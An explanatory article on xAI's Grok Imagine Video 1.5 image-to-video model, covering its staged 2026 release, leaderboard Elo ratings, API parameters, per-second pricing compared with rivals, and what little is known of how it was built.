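# Grok Imagine Video 1.5: xAI's image-to-video model, its release and its rankings

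## What image-to-video models do, and Grok Imagine before version 1.5

Grok Imagine Video 1.5 is an AI model that turns a still image and a written prompt into a short video with sound. It belongs to Grok Imagine, xAI's family of image and video generators, and came only four months after version 1.0. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company is now part of SpaceX, his rocket company. The model appeared on a public leaderboard at the end of May 2026. xAI announced a developer preview on June 3, and the regular release followed on June 16.

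### From a still image to a clip

Developers call this kind of generation image-to-video, as opposed to text-to-video, where a prompt is the only input. Cloudflare, a network company that offers the model on its platform, includes a sample request in its documentation page *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview*. The request consists of the prompt "Generate a slow and serene time-lapse", the web address of a still of the Milky Way, and a duration of 12 seconds. The still serves as the first frame, and the model generates every frame after it. The text-to-video sample in *Grok Imagine Video*, Cloudflare's page for version 1.0, has a prompt for a golden retriever running through a field of sunflowers, and the model has to determine what the dog looks like and where the camera is.

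A starting image gives the user more control than a text prompt alone. Many different videos can fit the same sentence, so two runs of the sunflower prompt can return two different dogs, and a user who dislikes the framing has to reword the prompt and pay for another clip. A still fixes the face, clothes, lighting and composition in advance, so the prompt only has to describe movement and sound. Stills also take far less computing than video, so the user can try dozens and animate the one that works. A film-maker who wants the same character in ten shots can start each shot from a picture of that character.

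The starting image has less control over the video as the clip runs. A portrait doesn't show the back of the sitter's head or the room behind the camera. Once the sitter turns round, the model has to fill in the missing parts, and faces and objects can change from how they first looked. Some models therefore also accept reference images, which set the look of a person, object or place without serving as the first frame. Seedance 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, accepts up to nine images in one request, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

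The main measures of a generated video are its length, resolution and frame rate. Clips are short. Seedance 2.0 makes 4 to 15 seconds at a time, and anything longer requires joining clips together. Resolution is named for the number of rows of pixels. In widescreen, 480p is 854 by 480 pixels, 720p is 1,280 by 720 and 1080p is 1,920 by 1,080, and each step up multiplies the number of pixels by about 2.25. Frame rate is the number of still pictures per second, usually 24 for cinema film. At that rate, a 10-second clip has 240 frames, one of which the user supplied.

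Native audio is sound that the model generates together with the video. With a silent model, the user has to add sound afterwards using another tool. Speech is harder than other sound because the lips have to match the syllables.

### How blind votes become a score

A generated video has no single correct version to check it against, so the best-known rankings of video models rely on human preference. In a blind pairwise vote, two models each produce a clip from the same input, and a judge who does not know which model made which clip picks the better one. The two such rankings that matter most for Grok Imagine come from Arena (formerly LMArena), a voting site open to the public, and Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm that screens its evaluators.

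Both turn the votes into Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess players. The probability P that a judge prefers model A to model B depends only on d, which is A's rating minus B's:

P = 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400))

Suppose model A has 1,300 points and model B has 1,200. Then d is 100, 10^(-0.25) is about 0.56, and P is 1/1.56, or 64%. Over 100 votes, A should win about 64 and B about 36. Other gaps work out as follows:

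| Lead in Elo points | Share of votes for the leader |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

So a model can lead a table by 10 points and still lose almost every second comparison.

To calculate the ratings, a program searches for the scores that make the formula's predicted percentages best fit the votes. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. For the same reason, ratings from different sites can't be compared directly. In spring 2026, for example, Seedance 2.0 had 1,454 points for image-to-video on Arena and 1,182 for image-to-video with sound at Artificial Analysis, though it was at or near the top of both tables.

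The formula also rates all models on a single scale. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A's predicted win rate against C is 76%. Real preferences may not fit this pattern, because one model may do better on faces and another on explosions. Ratings also don't measure how much better the winner looked, since a vote counts the same whether the judge barely preferred one clip or found the other unwatchable.

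Ratings also vary by chance because they are based on a finite number of votes, and confidence intervals measure this uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95% of repetitions. If model A wins 64 of 100 votes against model B, the best estimate of its lead is 100 points, with an interval from roughly 30 to 175. If A wins 6,400 of 10,000 votes, the estimate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 93 to 107.

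Seedance 2.0 led its nearest rival on Arena's image-to-video table by 10 points. Telling a lead of that size from a tie would take more than 4,500 votes in a direct match between two models. Arena labelled both models' results preliminary. Even a narrow confidence interval accounts only for random variation in the votes, and the choice of prompts or the kind of people who vote could also shift the result.

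### Grok Imagine up to version 1.0

xAI moved into video in March 2025, when it bought Hotshot, a startup that worked on video-generation tools. Grok Imagine reached paying subscribers of the social network X in mid-2025, according to Cliprise, a vendor of AI video tools, and a version 0.9 followed that October. Cliprise puts the longest clip before version 1.0 at eight seconds.

xAI released version 1.0 in two steps. On January 28, 2026, it opened a paid API, which lets developers call the model from their own programs. On February 2 it announced "Grok Imagine 1.0" for ordinary users, with 10-second clips, 720p resolution and better audio, and Musk declared it "in wide release", as Storyboard18 (2026) reported. xAI also said that Imagine had generated 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days, a figure that TechSpot (2026) repeated. That figure, which works out to about 480 videos a second,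 covers the versions before 1.0.

The new version took a text prompt, optionally with an image or an existing video. It made up to 10 seconds of video in the apps and up to 15 seconds at 480p or 720p through the API, according to another DeepLearning.AI article, *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*. The sound could include dialogue, effects and music. Users could direct the camera to pan, tilt or zoom. They could also edit footage by instructing the model to remove an object, swap a prop, turn summer into winter, or animate a character with their own recorded performance. They cut clips together to make longer videos. TechSpot described a 50-second film by Dogan Ural, xAI's creative ambassador, in which an android wakes up, flies over a landscape and plays the cello to a large audience.

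xAI promoted Grok Imagine on speed and price as much as quality. In its launch announcement, *Grok Imagine API* (2026), the company said its partners had told it that quality is not enough "if latency and cost make iteration painful". This is plausible, since most users generate several clips before they get one they like. Version 1.0 cost $4.20 per minute of video and ranked first at Artificial Analysis on its debut.

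xAI backed the pitch with tests of its own, which deserve some caution. For editing, it had human raters compare results side by side on IVEBench, a collection of source videos with editing instructions. They preferred Grok Imagine to Kling O1 57% of the time and to Runway's Aleph 64.1% of the time. By the Elo formula those are leads of about 50 and 100 points. But xAI published no number of votes, so nobody can put an interval around them.

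To compare speed, xAI ran 10 prompts 10 times each on every model and reported the median wait for an 8-second clip at 720p. It called its own model, Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora through their makers' own interfaces or cloud services, and the others through the reseller fal.ai, so any delay at fal.ai added to their measured times. Artificial Analysis, measuring separately, found version 1.0 in the middle of the field, averaging 110 seconds per video, compared with 39 for Vidu Q2, 89 for Kling 2.5 Turbo and 448 for Sora 2 Pro.

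By then Grok's reputation had also suffered, because X users had used it in late 2025 to make sexualised images of real people, including children.

### How xAI became part of SpaceX

Musk and 11 researchers founded xAI in March 2023, and its main product is the chatbot Grok. In March 2025 it combined with X Corp., the owner of X, which is how a video generator became part of a social network. On February 2, 2026, the day xAI released version 1.0 to users, SpaceX announced in a statement signed by Musk that it was acquiring xAI. People familiar with the deal put SpaceX's value at $1 trillion and xAI's at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

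On May 6, Musk wrote that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and that its products would carry the name SpaceXAI (Xinhua, *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company*, 2026). A notice on xAI's website already used the new name that day. The company officially switched on July 6, five months after the merger (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026), when its account posted "We are now @SpaceXAI" (Gizmodo, 2026).

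Version 1.5 came out between those two dates, and Cloudflare's page for the preview gives the maker as xAI.

On October 4 Musk agreed to a user's suggestion to rename SpaceXAI "SpaceXSI", following President Donald Trump's push to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The company adopted the new name on its website and in its legal terms within the month. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*, from November, uses the full name, SpaceX Super Intelligence.

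### The market in spring 2026

When xAI launched its API in January, its ranking table compared its text-to-video model with versions of Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora. Two months later, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue the Sora app and API. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* cites reports that the app's daily users had fallen from about 1 million at launch to under 500,000, while the service cost an estimated $1 million a day to run. If those figures are right, OpenAI was spending more than $2 a day on each daily user. OpenAI was also reportedly moving the computing power to coding and business products.

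Musk treated OpenAI's withdrawal of Sora as an opening. "The next Grok Imagine release will be epic," he wrote on March 25, and "We are doubling down" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora*, 2026). But Guodong Zhang, the co-founder who headed the Imagine team, had left xAI earlier that month.

Sora's exit did not leave the field empty, and the strongest new competition came from China:

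- ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 accepts text, images, video and audio together, can cut between several camera shots within one clip, and reached a huge audience when ByteDance put it into CapCut, a video editor with a reported 736 million monthly users on mobile.
- Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 turned up on the leaderboards in early April, while it was still in a closed test, and rose to first place in several categories.
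- Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, competed on price: its 2.5 Turbo model cost the same per minute as Grok Imagine 1.0, though without sound.
- Google's Veo 3.1 was the main American rival still standing, and at $12 per minute with audio its preview version cost nearly three times as much as Grok Imagine 1.0.

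## The rollout from preview to general availability

xAI released version 1.5 in stages over two months. Developers got it first, as a preview in the API. Users of the Grok website and mobile apps got a faster variant two weeks later. Text-to-video, which version 1.0 had offered from the start, came only on July 31.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who gained access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 30 | Release date of the preview in Vercel's catalogue | No known public access |
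| By May 31 | Preview on Arena's image-to-video table | Arena's voters, who judged its clips |
| June 3 | xAI announces the preview, and Vercel offers it the same day | Developers using xAI's API or Vercel |
| June 4 | Musk publicises Grok's arrival on Cloudflare | Cloudflare's customers |
| June 16 | General availability in the API, and release of 1.5 Fast | Users of grok.com and the mobile apps |
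| June 24 | 1080p in xAI's documentation, for image-to-video | Developers |
| July 31 | Text-to-video, native 1080p, image and voice references | Depends on the feature, country and plan |

### The preview

The earliest date given for the model is May 30, which Vercel lists as the preview's release date in its model catalogue. Vercel hosts websites and apps for developers and sells access to AI models. May 30 is probably the date of the model version rather than the date Vercel added it, because Vercel did not announce the model to its customers until June 3.

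By May 31 the preview was on Arena's image-to-video table, so people were voting on its clips before xAI had announced paid access for developers. Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 had reached the leaderboards in the same way in April. The exact day the preview was added is hard to confirm, because Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) has no entries between May 29 and June 2, and the entries for those two dates don't mention a Grok video model.

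xAI announced the model on June 3 in *Grok Imagine 1.5 Preview* (2026). It offered the model only through its API, under the name grok-imagine-video-1.5-preview, so using it required a developer account or an app built by someone who had one. The announcement covered only image-to-video, at up to 720p. Its sample request takes a picture of a helmet and asks for a 10-second clip in which the camera moves slowly in while embers drift across a battlefield. For longer scenes, xAI suggested preparing a still for each shot, animating each still and joining the clips. The technology news site The Decoder also described the preview as available through xAI's API.

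### What Vercel and Cloudflare offered

Vercel and Cloudflare both sell a product called AI Gateway. A developer's program sends each request to the gateway, which passes it to the company whose model the developer has chosen. This lets the developer try models from several companies with one account and one bill.

Vercel's customers got the preview on the day xAI announced it (Chitgopekar, Korman and Zheng, 2026, *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 on AI Gateway*). Vercel charges xAI's price with no markup and no platform fee. In its sample code, xAI's image generator makes a still of a white rabbit sprinting down a New York sidewalk, and the video model then animates it. Developers could therefore use version 1.5 to go from text to video in June by generating an image first.

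Vercel's notice also advertised expanded support for reference images, but xAI's documentation listed them as unsupported on version 1.5 until the end of July.

Cloudflare's customers got access next. According to Basenor's *Grok Models on Cloudflare AI Gateway*, xAI announced in a post dated June 3 that its models were on Cloudflare's gateway, and Musk wrote "Grok on Cloudflare" on June 4. The gateway carried xAI's text, image, audio and video models, and Noqta's *Cloudflare Partners with xAI to Bring Full Grok Model Suite* (2026), published on June 4, listed the version 1.5 preview among them.

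xAI's API and Vercel both offered the preview on June 3, and Cloudflare was not the first to have the model. Some people thought it was, perhaps because Musk's post drew nearly half a million views. Cloudflare also depends on xAI to generate the clips, so it was never an independent launch site.

A request through Cloudflare works as follows when the developer has no xAI account:

1. The developer's program sends Cloudflare the prompt and the address of the starting image, along with a Cloudflare token that identifies the customer.
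2. The gateway checks for an xAI key, first in the request and then among any keys that the developer has stored with Cloudflare. Finding none, it uses credentials that Cloudflare manages.
3. The gateway forwards the request to xAI, which generates the clip.
4. Cloudflare deducts xAI's price from credits that the developer bought in advance.

Cloudflare adds no markup to the price of a clip but charges a 5% fee on credit purchases, so $100 of credit costs $105, according to its *Unified Billing*. Cloudflare's sample response for the preview includes the label "keySource: Unified", which fits this payment method. Developers who already have an xAI key can use that key instead, and xAI then bills them directly.

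Press accounts disagreed about whether developers needed an xAI key and where the models ran. LatestLY's *xAI Deepens Partnership with Cloudflare, Grok Models Now Fully Integrated* (2026) reported that the Grok models were "actively running on Cloudflare's global infrastructure" and that developers still needed an xAI token. Noqta reported that they needed no separate xAI key. Cloudflare's documentation supports Noqta's account of the key but does not support the claim that Cloudflare runs the models.

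Cloudflare runs some AI models itself, in a service called Workers AI. Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026) distinguishes these models, whose names start with "@cf/", from models hosted by other companies. The names of xAI's models start with "xai/". *Grok Imagine Image*, Cloudflare's listing for xAI's image generator, labels the model "Proxied", meaning that Cloudflare relays requests to it.

Cloudflare relays requests to xAI instead of running the video model itself. It can retry a failed request up to five times, but customers can't make clips while xAI's service is down. Their pictures and prompts also pass through two companies instead of one. Cloudflare's gateway logs the content of requests and responses by default, though developers can turn that off.

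In return, customers can see their requests and costs in one place, limit how often a program calls a model and, since June 5, set spending caps for models with known prices. These tools may be worth the 5% to a company that already uses several AI providers, but they are less useful to a developer who only wants Grok videos.

### General availability and the conflicting dates

xAI ended the preview after 13 days. In xAI's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026), dated June 16, it declared the model generally available in the API under the shorter name grok-imagine-video-1.5. On the same day it put version 1.5 Fast, which it advertised as almost twice as quick as the previous model, on grok.com/imagine and in its iOS and Android apps.

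This was the effective launch for most people, who could now upload a picture and animate it without writing code. But the website and apps offered the Fast variant, while the API offered version 1.5, so clips made on the website or in the apps are not direct evidence of what the API model can do.

xAI announced three additions to the website and apps as well:

- Projects, listed in the left sidebar, let users group their work.
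- Users could start several agents in parallel, each working on its own prompt, where previously they had to wait for one generation to finish before starting the next.
- A search function found old images and videos in the user's library, which saved scrolling through them.

The parallel agents probably matter most to people who make many clips. xAI said it would roll out all three features "over the next few days", so some people who tried 1.5 Fast on the first evening would not have had them yet. These are app features, and API customers gained nothing from them because a developer's program could already keep its own files and send several requests.

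Published dates for this release range from June 16 to June 22, mostly because of time zones. Tech Dev Notes' *Developers* (2026), an entry in a log of changes to xAI's documentation, records the new model name at 04:17 UTC on June 17, which was 9:17 p.m. on June 16 in California. xAI posted on X that same evening in the Americas. X shows post times in the reader's own time zone, so the same post can appear under either date. The copy in The Tech Outlook's *xAI introduces its new image-to-video model, Grok Imagine Video 1.5* is dated June 17.

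The later dates refer to other events. Jinju Hong, writing for the Korean outlet Digital Today, gives June 18, the day the Japanese site Gigazine reported the release. Vercel's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5*, the catalogue page for the stable version, gives June 22, which is probably when Vercel added the model. June 16 is the best date to use because xAI's own announcement carries it and the documentation log has the same date.

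### What "preview" and "generally available" commit a provider to

When a company calls a model a preview, it is warning developers that it may still change, rename or withdraw the model. Developers can build with a preview, but at the risk that their product will break. A generally available model is one the company considers ready for products with paying customers. Developers then usually expect a stable name, a working service and some notice before the company withdraws the model.

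"Preview" and "general availability" have conventional meanings, but the details depend on each provider's contracts. xAI did not define either term or promise a minimum uptime or lifespan in its two June announcements.

How xAI later retired another model gives a better idea of what its customers can expect. The image generator grok-imagine-image-quality joined Arena's tables on May 6. In September xAI announced that it would retire the model on November 2, according to xAI's *Release Notes*. It published a migration guide and arranged for requests under the old name to go to a newer model, at a lower price per image. Developers had at least a month's notice, and their programs would keep running. But the pictures would come from a different model, so anyone who had chosen the old one for its look had to test again. The model lasted about six months from its first appearance on Arena, so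 general availability at xAI evidently doesn't mean that a model will stay available for years.

The API changed little when version 1.5 left preview. Tech Dev Notes reported a new model name but the same prices and rate limits (caps on how many requests a customer may send in a given time). xAI's sample requests in the two announcements differed only in the model name.

xAI did not say whether it had also altered the model. This matters for the rankings, because the votes on Arena's first entry were for clips from the preview. They describe the released version only to the extent that the two are the same, which seems likely after 13 days but isn't certain.

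Hong reported that xAI had discontinued the preview, and xAI removed the name from its documentation. But Vercel still listed the preview in its catalogue in November, telling developers they could stay on it while they moved their programs to the stable version, which it recommended for production. Vercel lists the stable model as spacexai/grok-imagine-video-1.5, following the company's change of name in July, so developers there had to update the maker's name as well as drop "preview".

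### The July 31 additions

Version 1.5 gained most of its missing features on July 31, when xAI published xAI's *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026). Users could now make a video from a prompt alone, generate it in native 1080p, and supply up to seven reference images and a voice. Access was uneven at first:

| Feature | Website and apps | API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text-to-video | Generally available on the web, iOS and Android | Open |
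| Native 1080p | Generally available on the web, iOS and Android | Open |
| Image references | US subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy and SuperGrok Plus, on the web and iOS | Open |
| Voice references | US subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy and SuperGrok Plus, on the web and iOS | On request |

SuperGrok Heavy and SuperGrok Plus are paid plans for Grok. xAI said it would extend reference images to all plans over the following days, but gave no date for other countries or for Android. On July 31, for example, subscribers in Germany could not yet use seven reference images in the app, although developers there could already do so through the API.

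Text-to-video combined two steps that users could already run separately. According to xAI's release notes, the service generates a still image from the prompt and then animates it. Vercel's rabbit example did the same in June with two requests. Anyone who wants to compare several images before paying for a video still has to generate them separately.

Reference images made it easier to change one element of a scene at a time. In xAI's examples, a user can keep the same man and move him to another podcast studio, or keep the studio and put a woman in his place. Without reference images, the user would first need a finished picture of each combination to use as the starting frame.

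The voice feature was narrower in the API than the announcement suggested. xAI wrote that a character could keep "the same face and the same voice in every scene", but its documentation allowed only preset voices from its existing text-to-speech list, up to three per clip, so developers could not upload a recording of a particular person. According to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes* (2026), xAI also limited the feature to trusted partners in the United States. Clips made from reference images were limited to 720p and could not use the new 1080p output.

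Five weeks before the July announcement, xAI had added 1080p to its API documentation for image-to-video with version 1.5, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes (2026-06-24)* (2026). In July, xAI extended it to text-to-video and to the website and apps, and called it "native", which normally means that a model generates every pixel at the stated size instead of enlarging a smaller picture. xAI did not explain whether the June version had worked differently.

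In November, Vercel's page for the stable model still directed developers to version 1.0 for text-only prompts, although version 1.5 had begun accepting them more than three months earlier.

On November 14 the Grok Imagine team announced another change in access for ordinary users, who could now create images and videos inside the Grok assistant, according to TecStudio's *Grok reúne criação de imagens e vídeos no mesmo assistente* (2026). That month the company also laid off around 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, The Information reported.

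## What the developer documentation specifies, and what a clip costs

A developer who wants a clip from version 1.5 sends xAI a prompt, a starting image, a length and a resolution. The price depends largely on length and resolution, because xAI charges by the second, at a higher rate for higher resolutions. A 10-second clip at 720p costs $1.41, twice as much as on version 1.0.

### One request, field by field

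The sample request that xAI published with the June 16 release, the one with the helmet on a battlefield, has five fields:

| Field | Value in the sample | What it sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| model | grok-imagine-video-1.5 | Which model makes the clip |
| prompt | A slow push-in, drifting embers, the crest moving in the wind | Action, camera movement and sound |
| image_url | The web address of helmet.jpg | The first frame |
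| duration | 10 | Length in seconds |
| resolution | 720p | Size of the picture |

These are the names in xAI's Python software kit. A program that calls the API without the kit puts the address in a field called "image" instead, as in xAI's *Video Overview*, a guide from May. Either way, the developer describes the camera move, pacing and sound in ordinary language in the prompt.

Generation can take several minutes, so xAI doesn't return the clip in its first reply. xAI's *Video Generation*, the company's current guide, describes the exchange:

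1. The program sends the request with the developer's secret key, and xAI replies with an identification number for the job.
2. The program asks for the job's status every few seconds. The answer is "pending", "done" or "failed".
3. Once the job is done, xAI's reply contains a web address for the finished video, its length in seconds, the model's name and a moderation field.
4. The program downloads the file promptly, because the address is temporary.

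xAI's software kits do the waiting automatically. The Python kit checks once a second and gives up after 10 minutes unless the developer changes those settings.

A failed job returns an error code. "Service_unavailable" means that xAI is overloaded and the developer should try again later. "Invalid_argument" covers both ordinary mistakes, such as a 20-second duration, and content that xAI's moderation has blocked, so the developer has to read the accompanying message to tell which.

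### Limits at launch and in November

LLM Reference, a catalogue of AI models, used xAI's documentation to describe the preview as producing MP4 files with sound at 24 frames per second, in 480p or 720p. It gave the clip length as 6 to 15 seconds, but Cloudflare's listing gave a minimum of one second, as does xAI's current guide.

| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Up to 15 seconds | 1 to 15 seconds, 8 by default |
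| Resolution | 480p or 720p | 480p (the default), 720p or 1080p |
| Inputs | One image and a prompt | A prompt, a starting image, up to 14 reference images, up to 3 preset voices, or fixed later frames |
| Rate limit | 60 requests a minute | 10 requests a second |

xAI's *Image & Video Overview* lists a limit of 14 reference images, double the seven that xAI announced in July. Developers can also fix the last frame of a clip and up to four intermediate frames. However, xAI treats a request that combines a starting image with a fixed last frame as reference-to-video, which has a maximum resolution of 720p.

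For text-to-video, developers can choose among nine aspect ratios, from vertical 9:16 for phones to 5:2 for web banners. An image-to-video clip always takes the aspect ratio of its starting image, and the service ignores any other ratio requested, so anyone who wants a vertical clip from a wide photograph has to crop the photograph first.

The Context's *Grok Imagine 1.5 Shows the Real Pricing Shape of API Video* (2026) reported a rate limit of 60 requests a minute on June 10, and the limit has since risen to 600. Sixty was already plenty for a film-maker, so the increase mainly helps apps with many users. It also makes mistakes more expensive, because a faulty program that requested 10-second clips at the full rate could run up $846 in a minute.

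### Why Cloudflare's list of options is not proof of a feature

Cloudflare listed options for the preview that xAI's launch documentation did not support. Developers could apparently generate, edit or extend a video, choose a frame size of 1,920 by 1,080, and supply up to 10 items, probably reference images. Even in November, xAI offered editing and extension only on version 1.0.

The extra options probably came from the older model's entry. Cloudflare describes version 1.0 with the same phrase, "Generates, edits, and extends videos from text and image inputs". The preview's options were also inconsistent, since one field stopped at 720p and another went up to 1080p. Vercel listed only image, text, duration and aspect ratio as the main parameters for the same preview.

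A parameter list shows which fields a developer may fill in, but not how xAI's service will handle them. The service may follow an instruction, ignore it, as it does with the aspect ratio for image-to-video, or refuse the job. The error code "failed_precondition" covers operations that the chosen model can't perform, such as editing or extension.

Testing a feature is more reliable than reading the list, but a test of resolution has to check more than the file's dimensions. A file that measures 1,920 by 1,080 pixels could be an enlarged 720p video, which is how xAI's cheaper model, version 1.5 Lite, produces its 1080p clips.

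### The price of a clip

By late November xAI was charging $0.08 per second at 480p, $0.14 at 720p and $0.25 at 1080p, plus $0.01 for each input image. The 480p and 720p prices had not changed since June. A 10-second clip at 720p made from one image therefore cost $1.41 (10 × $0.14 + $0.01).

For version 1.0, xAI charged $0.05 per second at 480p and $0.07 at 720p in June, plus $0.002 per image. In this table the clip prices include one image, and the price per minute covers only the video:

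| Model and resolution | 6-second clip | 10-second clip | Per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0, 480p | $0.30 | $0.50 | $3.00 |
| Version 1.0, 720p | $0.42 | $0.70 | $4.20 |
| Version 1.5, 480p | $0.49 | $0.81 | $4.80 |
| Version 1.5, 720p | $0.85 | $1.41 | $8.40 |
| Version 1.5, 1080p | $1.51 | $2.51 | $15.00 |

xAI doubled the price at 720p and raised it by 60% at 480p. A developer who specifies neither duration nor resolution gets the default 8-second clip at 480p, which costs $0.65.

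The image fee rose fivefold but is still about 1% of the price of a 6-second clip at 720p. Using 14 reference images costs $0.14, the same as one more second of video. Preset voices are free.

Developers who care more about cost than quality can use version 1.5 Lite, which starts at $0.02 per second, a quarter of the lowest price for version 1.5.

### The "$4.20 a minute" error

Many reports of the June release gave the price of version 1.5 as $4.20 per minute, which was the price of version 1.0 at 720p. StreamingMeme's *xAI launches Grok Video 1.5 at 86% lower price than Sora* (2026), a summary of a TechTimes story, gives both $4.20 per minute and $0.14 per second for 720p. These figures conflict, because $0.14 per second is $8.40 per minute.

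The 86% in that headline appears to depend on the same mistake. It matches the saving from paying $4.20 a minute instead of $30, the price that *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* gives for OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro. At the correct price of $8.40, the saving is 72%. It is 53% against the 720p price of Sora 2 Pro, which RCTV's *AI Video Weekly Roundup* (2026) gives as $0.30 per second, or $18 a minute.

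RCTV, a newsletter on AI video, correctly traced the $4.20 figure to the original model. But it wrongly reported that version 1.5 cost $0.08 per second "regardless of resolution" and that the $0.14 price appeared nowhere in xAI's documentation. The Context had reported both prices from xAI's model page 12 days earlier. RCTV probably missed the higher price because the page displays $0.08 prominently and lists the prices for each resolution in a table further down.

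In August, Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* listed version 1.5 at $8.40 a minute and version 1.0 at $4.20.

### How the price compares with rivals

Version 1.5 is in the middle of the field at 720p and fairly expensive at 1080p. The two main price comparisons make different assumptions:

- Arena (2026) publishes a median cost per video, with no common clip length. Its $1.12 for version 1.5, which it labels 720p, equals 8 seconds at $0.14.
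- Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* gives a price per minute at 1080p on the maker's own API. Where a model doesn't offer 1080p, the firm uses the closest resolution, according to Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, and its standard clip is 10 seconds long.

| Model | Arena, cost per video (December 1) | Artificial Analysis, price per minute (October 26) |
| --- | --- | --- |
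| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | $1.12 | $15.00 |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | $1.00 | $9.12 |
| MiniMax H3 | $1.30 | $4.80 (at 768p) |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | $1.40 | $14.40 |
| Seedance 2.0 | $1.51 (at 720p) | $22.45 |
| Wan 3.0 | $2.00 | $12.00 |
| Seedance 2.5 | $2.31 (at 720p) | $34.12 |

Among the 15 highest-rated models on Arena's table, seven cost less per video than version 1.5 and seven cost more. On Artificial Analysis's table, only four of the 21 other models with a listed price cost more than version 1.5.

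Arena's figures can exaggerate price differences because the clips vary in length. In August, Artificial Analysis listed Seedance 2.0 at $9.07 a minute for 720p, or about $0.151 per second. Ten seconds at that price cost $1.51, the same as Arena's figure. If Arena's median Seedance clip is 10 seconds long and its median Grok clip is 8, Seedance costs 35% more per video but only 8% more per second.

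The price Artificial Analysis listed for version 1.5 rose from $8.40 in August to $15.00 in October, but xAI had not raised its prices. The first figure is for 720p video and the second is for 1080p. A footnote to the August table incorrectly described the version 1.5 price as a 1080p price. The firm's separate *Video Model Comparisons* page bases prices on 5-second clips at 720p, so readers need to check the settings before quoting any of the firm's figures.

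By December, version 1.5 looked like less of a bargain. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash cost $0.70 per video on Arena and had a higher rating. Arena's list of the models with the best score for their cost includes version 1.0 but not version 1.5.

### What a finished minute costs

The price of a clip understates the cost of a film because people discard many of their clips. Suppose a film-maker wants one minute at 720p, made of six 10-second shots, each starting from its own still. If every first attempt were good enough, the minute would cost 6 × $1.41 = $8.46. If the film-maker keeps only one take in four, it takes 24 clips on average:

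24 × $1.41 = $33.84

The same 24 takes would cost $16.85 on version 1.0 and $60.24 on version 1.5 at 1080p. At 720p, version 1.5 costs the same per usable clip as version 1.0 if the film-maker keeps twice as many of its takes, for example one in four instead of one in eight.

One in four is an assumption, and the real share of good takes depends on the shot and on how demanding the film-maker is. If each take has an independent 25% chance of being good, four takes of the same shot will all fail 32% of the time (0.75^4). The number of takes needed for the whole minute has a standard deviation of about 8.5, or $12 at this price, so a budget of exactly $33.84 would often run out.

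Unused seconds also cost money. A filmmaker who cuts every 10-second clip down to its best 5 seconds needs 12 shots instead of six, which doubles the bill to $67.68. Requesting 5-second clips instead would cost about $34.

Generating several candidate stills before making the clips adds little to the cost. xAI's current image generator costs $0.04 per image, so 10 candidates for each of the six starting images cost $2.40.

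EmpirioLabs, which resells access to the model, charges for videos that the safety check blocks after generation, and attributes this rule to xAI's usage policy. It does not charge for requests that fail before the model has produced any video.

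## How the model is built, as far as its makers have said

xAI has not published the architecture of version 1.5, its size or its training data. In the June 3 announcement, xAI explained only what a developer should send and what comes back. On June 16, xAI added one technical detail: the model makes sound effects, ambience and dialogue "in the same pass". The July 31 announcement has one more, about text-to-video.

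As of early December, xAI does not appear to have released a technical report or a full model card, the document in which a developer usually describes how it built and tested a model. *Grok Imagine* (2026), a guide from invideo, which offers the model on its own platform, quotes "xAI's own model card", but the quoted sentences come almost word for word from the June 3 announcement and concern how closely a clip follows its starting image. invideo also found no frame rate in xAI's documentation, so the 24 frames per second that LLM Reference lists for the preview may have no official source.

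xAI has gone to court to keep its training data secret. A California law, AB 2013, requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to publish documentation about their training data. On December 29, 2025, xAI sued to block it, arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The case reached an appeals court, which was expected to rule in late 2026, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a policy group's page on the case.

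The glossary in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, calls X a "data engine" for the company's AI. This is one small hint that videos posted on X may have helped to train Grok Imagine, but the phrase is too general to establish it.

### The usual way to build a video model

The fullest account from anyone who worked on Grok Imagine is a June 2026 interview with the engineer Ethan He on the Latent Space podcast, titled *Why Video Agent models are next*. He had worked on Cosmos, NVIDIA's video model, before joining xAI in mid-2025, and had left xAI by the time of the recording. When asked how xAI built its models, he said he could not comment on the specifics, but he called the process "quite standard" and took his examples from Cosmos. His description therefore applies to version 1.5 only as far as xAI followed common practice.

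Developers start by captioning videos, because a model can learn what "a dog runs through sunflowers" looks like only from videos paired with accurate descriptions, and the internet has few of those. Ethan He gave the example of a video of mountains titled "I'm so happy today". Another AI model, which can interpret pictures, writes the captions, but developers must first train it on captions written by people. The Cosmos team told its human labellers to include enough detail for a blind person to reconstruct the scene. Developers also leave a small share of the videos without captions, which helps the video model generalise.

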